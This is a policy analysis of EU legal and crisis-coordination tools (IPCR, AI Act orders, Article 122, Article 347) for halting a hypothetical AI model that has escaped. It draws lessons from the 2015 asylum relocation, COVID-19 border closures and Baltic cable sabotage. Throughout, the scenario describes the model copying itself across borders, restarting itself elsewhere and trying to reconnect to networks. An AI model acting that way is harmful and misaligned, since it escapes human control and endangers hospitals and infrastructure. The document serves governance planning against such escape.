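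State A could defend its ban by treating domestic and foreign companies alike, setting an end date, and showing that other software was available. It could also rely on the provision that leaves national security to the member states, although the Court of Justice does not let a government escape EU law merely by citing national security. Even without the emergency mode, the ordinary rules on free movement would require State A to justify its ban, but they would let it weigh the danger against the shortage. The emergency mode's outright prohibitions leave less room for such weighing.

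The rules make sense when a government keeps masks or generators from its neighbours, but they suit an AI emergency less well because the service that State A blocks may be the source of the danger. The Council could reduce the conflict by describing the crisis-relevant services narrowly enough to exclude the escaped model. An EU-wide halt would largely remove the conflict, since the model would then be unlawful in State B too.

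IMERA would still help carry out a halt. Governments must not block the travel of people who provide crisis-relevant services, or the transport of their equipment, so specialists searching for copies could cross borders if the Council had listed their work as crisis-relevant. The Commission could also buy replacement software for several governments at once.

### Using the powers in the hypothetical case

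If the company in the hypothetical case has released the model in the EU, the Commission could send it an interim order and an Article 93 request on the day the evidence arrives. These would require the company to stop supplying the model in the EU and disable customers' access. The Commission could demand access to the weights and the hosting infrastructure as soon as it had consulted the AI Board. State B could object at the IPCR roundtable, but it would have no vote on these measures.

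The order would work well for copies the company still controls but would do little about the others. The AI Act's powers over providers do not apply to a cloud operator in State B that rents machines to whoever has the escaped copy, because that operator is not the model's provider. The order would also not stop training in State A or the United States. If the company had never released the model, the Commission would have no supply to restrict and might only be able to press the company to act voluntarily.

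An Article 122 measure could fill most of these gaps inside the EU. The Commission could propose it when it sent the first order. The measure might prohibit anyone in the EU from running or training the model for 30 days, require data centres to search for copies and disconnect them, allow hospitals a short, supervised transition, and require governments to enforce the ban. It would need its own penalties, or a duty on governments to set them. If a qualified majority of governments agreed, the halt would bind State B.

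One reason to begin with the AI Act is that the Commission can act alone, days before the Council could vote. Another is that if copies are still running after the company complies, the Council can point to that specific gap when it explains why it needs Article 122. But the Council needs at least a few days to prepare, so it would be a mistake to wait for the first order to fail before starting.

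Neither order would stop copies outside the EU unless the company could disable them itself. Inside the EU, the Commission has no police and no engineers stationed in data centres, so if an operator in State B ignored the order, State B's own authorities would have to send someone to disconnect the machines. A government that had voted against the halt might delay, and governments have openly defied a binding Council decision before, over the relocation of refugees.

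## Would governments halt AI work together?

In an AI emergency, governments would probably share information within days. Past crises suggest that some would then refuse to act and others would act alone. In 2015, the Council ordered member states to take in asylum seekers, and three of those states took in 12 people in total. In 2020, 14 member states brought back border checks in response to COVID-19 with little coordination, although the IPCR was active the whole time.

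### Relocating 120,000 people by majority vote

Record numbers of people sought asylum in the EU in 2015, and Greece and Italy, where many of them landed, could not cope alone. Article 78(3) TFEU lets the Council adopt provisional measures to help a member state that faces a sudden inflow of people from outside the EU. The Commission proposes the measures, the Council consults the European Parliament, and a qualified majority of governments can adopt them.

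The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2015/1601* (2015) required governments to relocate 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece. The Council adopted the decision 13 days after the Commission proposed it on 9 September 2015. According to the European Parliament's *International protection*, the first 66,000 places included 50,400 for people in Greece, and the other 54,000 were to follow from September 2016.

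The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2015) record that the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against the decision and Finland abstained. The five countries together had about a tenth of the EU's population and would have needed more than 35% to block it. The Czech government warned that the scheme would "never be functional". It wanted governments to adopt such decisions by consensus, partly because it thought decisions made without it would be hard to enforce. Finland was willing to take about 2,400 people but objected to a binding quota.

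The IPCR had no part in this order. The Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the EU had opened a monitoring page in mid-September, but it activated information-sharing mode only on 30 October, 38 days after the vote, and full mode on 9 November. EUISS's *The IPCR arrangements* (2015) attributes the slow start to disagreements among governments over how to handle the crisis, and suggests that ten days of sharing information helped them rebuild trust. In its announcement, *Migratory crisis* (2015), the Presidency listed better implementation of measures already agreed among its aims. On the day of full activation, the Council of the EU (2015) was still urging governments to report how many people they could take first, preferably within a week.

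MPI Europe's *After the Storm*, a review that builds on work for the Council's secretariat, found that officials began the crisis without timely data or clear chains of command but later made real progress on sharing information.

The relocations went much less well. By the time the scheme and a smaller one for 40,000 people ended in September 2017, governments had relocated 34,705 people, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Migration management in Greece and Italy* (2019). That was 22% of the combined target of 160,000 and 35% of the 98,256 places governments had legally agreed to provide.

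Poland and Hungary took nobody, and the Czech Republic took 12 people. But the three were assigned only about 10,200 places, so their refusal accounts for less than a sixth of the shortfall. The auditors mainly blame a slow start in Greece and Italy, where officials failed to identify many eligible people and get them to apply. Germany and France voted for the scheme but each took well under half of its share, while Finland abstained and took almost all of its share.

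### How long the Court took

Slovakia and Hungary asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the relocation decision. The Court dismissed their case on 6 September 2017, almost two years after the vote and 20 days before the scheme expired. In *Commission v Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic* (2020), it ruled against the three governments that had refused to take part. That ruling came on 2 April 2020, four and a half years after the vote, when they could no longer join the scheme because it had expired.

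The judgment would still help State A, because the Court rejected several excuses that State B might use:

- **Security.** Poland and Hungary relied on their responsibility for internal security. The Court replied that a government could turn away an individual on specific evidence of danger, but could not cite security in general to stop taking part.
- **A scheme that does not work.** A government may not ignore a binding decision because it has concluded by itself that the decision is ineffective.
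- **Other help.** The Czech Republic had to relocate people whatever other aid it gave Greece and Italy. State B could not answer a binding halt by sending generators, as it might answer a request under the solidarity clause.

The case also shows a problem with short orders. The Court could hear it after the scheme had expired because the Commission's final deadline for compliance, 23 August 2017, fell before the expiry date. A 30-day AI halt might end before the Commission had set a deadline, and the Court might then be unable even to declare that State B had broken the law. The Commission can set very short deadlines in urgent cases, but it would need to do so within the first days of a refusal.

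An AI halt would in some ways be easier for governments than relocation was. Officials had to interview, match and transport thousands of people over two years, whereas a few engineers at a handful of data centres might be able to disconnect a model in an afternoon. The poor relocation figures therefore make a halt look harder to carry out than it would be.

They also understate the harm a refusal would do in an AI emergency. Each person Finland took in was safe whether or not Hungary took anyone. But if State B keeps copies of a dangerous model running, shutdowns elsewhere may achieve very little.

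### Closed borders in 2020

Doctors identified the first COVID-19 cases in the EU on 24 January 2020, and the Croatian Presidency put the IPCR into information-sharing mode four days later, according to the Council of the EU's *COVID-19 Presidency discussion paper* (2020). The IPCR moved to full activation on 2 March. Governments therefore had five weeks of shared reports before the rush of national restrictions in March.

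| Date | Step | Who decided | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2020 | IPCR in information-sharing mode | Croatian Presidency | None outside the IPCR |
| 2 March 2020 | IPCR in full activation | Croatian Presidency | None outside the IPCR |
| 4 March 2020 | Ban on exporting masks and other protective equipment | Germany | Binding in Germany |
| 14 March 2020 | Licences for exporting protective equipment from the EU | Commission | Binding throughout the EU |
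| 16 March 2020 | Guidelines on border management | Commission | Not binding |
| 16 March 2020 | Checks at the borders with five neighbours | Germany | Binding in Germany |
| 18 March 2020 | €750 billion programme for buying assets | European Central Bank | The bank's own decision |
| October 2020 | Common criteria for travel restrictions | Council | Recommendation |
| July 2021 | EU-wide COVID certificates | Parliament and Council | Binding throughout the EU |

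In March 2020, the binding steps came from whoever already had the power to take them. France requisitioned masks the day after the IPCR went into full activation, and Germany banned exports a day later. The Commission could require export licences without a new law because trade with the rest of the world is an exclusive EU power. In return, it pressed governments to lift their bans on sales to other member states, and Germany lifted its ban on 19 March. Where the EU had no such power, as with travel restrictions, a common policy took seven months and was only a recommendation.

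The IPCR was mainly used to track the measures taken across Europe. Cloos (2023), writing for the Egmont Institute, describes daily monitoring and rapid exchanges about them. Wahl (2020), in *Coronavirus Dominates JHA Council Meeting of March 2020*, reports that interior ministers were still discussing how to make full use of the IPCR on 13 March 2020.

The Council of the EU's *IPCR High-level Roundtable* (2020), an agenda from 31 March, gave ambassadors two hours to discuss medical supplies, stranded citizens and the single market. On the single market, they were to check progress on "Green Lanes", the Commission's scheme for keeping lorries moving across borders, and compliance with the Commission's border guidelines. The IPCR may well have helped by showing ambassadors where lorries were stuck and which government could clear the way, but the measures they were checking came from the Commission.

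The solidarity clause was also before the ambassadors, as one of three headings in the conclusions of the 25 March roundtable, but no government invoked it. Statewatch's *The EU Integrated Political Crisis Response Arrangements* published those conclusions.

The European Court of Auditors' *Free movement in the EU during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) describes how little EU governments coordinated. In May 2021, 12 of them were still not sending the weekly regional data that the Council had recommended six months earlier. The Commission told the auditors that it knew of no unreported border checks, but the auditors found some in Slovenia and Slovakia. Border checks happen in public and the Commission still missed some, so it could easily miss a few racks of servers that a government had promised to disconnect but left running.

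The auditors also considered court action unsuitable for a pandemic, because cases take years while restrictions change within weeks. But the single market was damaged quickly. *Lessons from the Pandemic* (2022), from Sweden's single market agency, the National Board of Trade, reports that unilateral measures harmed three of the market's four freedoms.

The COVID-19 crisis of spring 2020 resembles an AI emergency more closely than the migration crisis does in its speed and uncertainty. A virus and a self-copying model both spread while officials are still arguing about the evidence. But the incentives differ. Closing a border or blocking mask exports protected the country that did it, or at least seemed to. A country that stops a training run bears most of the loss, while every other country shares the benefit.

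Governments would therefore probably be quick to take steps equivalent to closing a border, such as banning their hospitals from using the model or blocking its network traffic. They might be much slower to shut down a profitable data centre at home.

### Sabotage in the Baltic Sea

In both earlier crises, everybody at least knew what was happening. That is less true of the suspected sabotage in the Baltic Sea, for which Hollander and van Loon worked through three scenarios of increasing severity:

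1. **Two data cables between Estonia and Sweden fail almost at once, and nobody knows why.** National cyber teams and ENISA deal with it. The Council and the EU's diplomats hear nothing unless a government raises it.
2. **Someone cuts a power cable and several data cables near Finland, and witnesses see a Russian-linked ship behaving erratically.** The Presidency activates the IPCR, but only in information-sharing mode. The Commission and the High Representative condemn the interference. Finland does not invoke the solidarity clause.
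3. **Attackers damage cables in the Baltic, the North Sea and the Arctic.** The IPCR goes into full activation, EU leaders hold an emergency summit, and NATO protects the repair ships.

The study finds that even in the third scenario, the EU "coordinates but cannot command". An incident reaches ministers mainly when a government chooses to raise it, and governments avoid the treaty clauses that might commit them to more. Military intelligence and civilian reports go through separate systems, so officials have to make decisions with incomplete information.

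Responsibility shifts as a crisis grows. The Commission and ENISA deal with the technical fault, the Council and the diplomatic service take over when the crisis becomes political, and the European Council and NATO lead in the worst case. An AI emergency could go through all of these stages in one week, and each time the people taking charge would be new to the problem. Hollander and van Loon propose that the Commission lead operations while the Council sets the direction, but they report that some large member states are reluctant to accept this.

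These findings come from scenarios and interviews, so they are weaker evidence than the relocation figures. They are still relevant to an AI emergency because private companies own most of the cables, as they do most AI data centres, and the EU has no body with legal authority to protect the cables.

The main difference is that everyone around the Baltic, except whoever cut the cables, wants them working again, while States A and B disagree about what a good outcome would be. AI work can also be moved elsewhere, unlike a cable.

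### The holdout problem

An AI model can move quickly to another country. A model with a trillion parameters takes up roughly one or two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in less than half an hour. If State A closes a data centre that runs the model, the operator could restart it in State B the same evening, or the model could restart itself there. State A would then have lost the business without becoming much safer.

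This gives every government a reason to wait for the others. A minister might be willing to close a site if all the neighbouring states did the same, but not if one of them would gain the customers. State B could become the model's host without wanting to, simply because its officials were slow.

Health officials faced a similar problem with border closures during COVID-19. According to the European Court of Auditors, the EU's disease agency advised in May 2020 that closing borders could delay the virus's arrival only if countries closed them early and almost completely. The agency thought this feasible only in special cases, such as small, isolated islands.

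If State B holds out, a halt to training could still last for some time, but a halt to running a finished model might not last a day, because that work is easier to move. Running a copy takes a modest number of chips, which many data centres could rent out at short notice. Training a frontier model takes thousands of the best chips working together for weeks, and State B may have no such cluster idle.

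An AI halt might shut down data centres in only two or three countries. The other governments would give up little by voting for it, which should make a qualified majority easier to find than in 2015, when every participating country had to take in asylum seekers and so had a reason to object. But the outvoted governments would be the ones with the data centres, and they would control the police and inspectors needed to enforce the halt.

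If an order to the company covered its model anywhere in the EU, there would be no gain from moving to State B. Governments could also forbid businesses on their territory to use the model hosted in State B, which would leave the host with fewer paying customers. Someone still has to disconnect the machines running any escaped copies.

### The duty to consult

The treaties contain a duty that could at least bring State B into talks. Article 347 TFEU requires member states to consult each other about emergency measures that one of them may have to take, so that they can act together to keep the internal market functioning. The article covers serious internal disturbances that affect law and order, war, international tension serious enough to threaten war, and obligations a state has accepted to maintain peace and international security.

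An escaped model that has hurt nobody fits none of these. A blackout caused by AI might qualify if it led to looting, as might a grave confrontation with a hostile state that had stolen the model. In those cases, State B would have a legal duty to discuss State A's measures, although it has no legal duty to attend an IPCR roundtable. The article does not specify where the talks should take place, so a roundtable would be suitable.

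The duty is only to consult, so State B does not have to agree or to copy what State A does. The talks are also meant to protect trade, so State B could use them to ask State A to soften its ban.

Article 347 might be more useful to State A as a defence of its own halt. If the Commission or another member state thinks a government is misusing these emergency powers, Article 348 lets it take the case directly to the Court of Justice, which hears such cases in private. The Commission used this procedure after Greece closed its border to trade with Macedonia (now North Macedonia) in February 1994. That June, the Court refused to suspend the embargo. Greece lifted it in the autumn of 1995, before the Court had ruled on whether it was lawful. A government that acts alone under Article 347 may therefore keep its measures in place for many months.

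### Monday: the first alert

Suppose the alert in the hypothetical case comes on a Monday morning. The evidence is good, the model is already on sale in the EU, and neither State A nor State B holds the Presidency. By noon, State A's cybersecurity authority has read the logs and sent them to the AI Office and the Presidency. That evening, the company confirms that copies of the model are running on machines it never assigned to them.

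The Presidency activates the IPCR in full, and the ambassadors meet that night. They share the logs and a list of the known locations. They agree to meet again at eight the next morning and to say nothing in public until then. At midnight every escaped copy is still running, and nobody has signed a legal order unless State A's minister has decided to stop the training run at once under national law.

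This account of Monday is optimistic, given how long Croatia and Luxembourg took to reach full activation. The rest of the week could go at least three ways.

### If all the governments agree

| When | Information shared | Agreement | Who signs the order | Still to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | First situation report; what State B's hospitals need | One hour on Wednesday for disconnecting the known copies; one public message | Ministers or regulators in States A and B; the Commission, for its order to the company | Every known copy is running until Wednesday |
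| Wednesday and Thursday | Results of the shutdown; network traces of new copies | Who searches where; which countries lend hospital staff | National authorities wherever a copy turns up | Hidden copies; countries with no legal power to disconnect them |
| Friday to Sunday | Second report, including failures and side effects | What evidence would justify lifting the halt | The Commission, if it proposes an EU-wide measure under Article 122 | Copies outside the EU; the company's plans for a successor model |

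Even with full agreement, national authorities and the Commission still have to sign the orders. The IPCR helps by coordinating a common hour for the orders to take effect. State C's authorities can help by securing records at the company's subsidiary.

The plan could easily fail over an exception for State B's hospitals. If the hospitals get two extra days, their copies stay connected while the others go offline, and any that the model has tampered with could spread it again. Investigators might not know how to isolate those machines until Thursday.

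Some governments would also need a judge's permission or a new law to disconnect a private data centre. An Article 122 measure could fill such legal gaps, but probably not within a few days.

By the end of the week, the known copies in the EU are off and the training run has stopped. Teams are still searching for dormant copies. Nobody has settled who decides when the halt ends, and that may be harder to agree on than starting it, because the hospitals and the company will be pressing for an end date.

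### If State B refuses

| When | Information shared | Agreement | Who signs the order | Still to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | The same report, without State B's list of machines | The other governments support a halt | State A's minister, for the training run; the Commission, for its order to the company | Escaped copies in State B |
| Wednesday and Thursday | Signs that more copies are starting in State B | Help for State B's hospitals; no agreement on a shutdown | The Commission, for an Article 122 proposal; some governments, for bans on using the model | The same copies, and the new ones |
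| Friday to Sunday | State B's objections; evidence of economic danger | Perhaps a majority for an EU-wide halt | The minister who chairs the Council, if the vote takes place | Disconnecting machines in State B |

The Commission's order covers the copies the company still controls, including those State B's hospitals rent, so State B's refusal does not protect them. By Wednesday, State B may have lost the service it wanted to keep, while the escaped copies are still running. A good offer of replacement software and extra doctors could then change its government's mind.

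If it does not, ambassadors could negotiate an Article 122 measure from Wednesday night, and governments could vote in writing over the weekend. Ambassadors improvised in March 2020, Cloos recounts, when they agreed on exceptional arrangements to keep the Council deciding while ministers could hardly meet in person. But even the freeze of Russian assets took nine days, so a vote in the second week is more likely.

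An Article 122 regulation would have an advantage over the relocation decision because it can bind the data centre's operator directly. Only governments could admit asylum seekers, so the relocation decision had no effect in Hungary when its government refused. A cautious operator might obey a regulation even if State B's ministers did nothing, since it would otherwise face penalties and perhaps claims from anyone the model harmed. A hospital in State A could also ask a court in State B to enforce the regulation, because national courts must apply EU law.

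If the operator ignored the order too, the Commission could ask the Court of Justice for an urgent order, but Poland kept the Turów mine open despite receiving one. State A and its neighbours would probably block network traffic from the data centre, much as governments closed borders in 2020. The block would slow the model but also cut off ordinary businesses that use the same machines. If the situation was grave enough for Article 347, the governments would have to consult State B about the block but would not need its consent.

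On Sunday night, the training run and the company's own copies are off. The escaped copies in State B are running, and more may have joined them since Tuesday.

### If the decisive computers are outside the EU

In the third version, the investigators learn on Tuesday that the copies in Europe are minor. The copies that direct the others and keep making new ones run in a data centre in the United States.

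| When | Information shared | Agreement | Who signs the order | Still to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Logs from Europe, and whatever the US government will release | A joint request to Washington | National authorities and the Commission, for the copies in the EU | The decisive copies |
| Wednesday and Thursday | Attempts by the model to reconnect to European networks | Which connections to block; protection for hospitals and power grids | National regulators, for orders to network operators | The decisive copies |
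| Friday to Sunday | The US answer | How long Europe keeps its own halt in place | A US authority, or nobody | Everything outside the EU, if the answer is no |

The Presidency can invite a US official to the roundtable, as Croatia invited Norway and Switzerland in March 2020, and that official would be the most important participant. The 27 EU governments could offer the US evidence, specialists and a common position. If the US agreed, the two sides could disconnect their copies of the AI at the same hour.

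The EU has few ways to force a shutdown outside its territory. A sanction against someone abroad would fall under foreign policy, where State B could veto it. The company is a better target. The Commission could argue that the company's model creates a systemic risk in the EU as long as the American copies can reach European networks, and keep the model off the EU market until the company has dealt with those copies. A company with large European sales might then shut down the American copies without waiting for its own government, provided it still controlled them.

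In this version, the halt in Europe can weaken even if State B does not refuse. By Thursday, hospital managers in several countries would be asking why they had to give up the model while it kept running across the Atlantic. Ministers could reasonably answer that a copy inside a hospital's network can do more immediate damage than one on another continent. They would find it harder to explain why State A's training run should stay halted if a similar run was continuing in Texas.

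If the Americans said no, the governments could spend the weekend patching hospital systems, disconnecting power stations from the internet, and preparing to ask for civil protection help.
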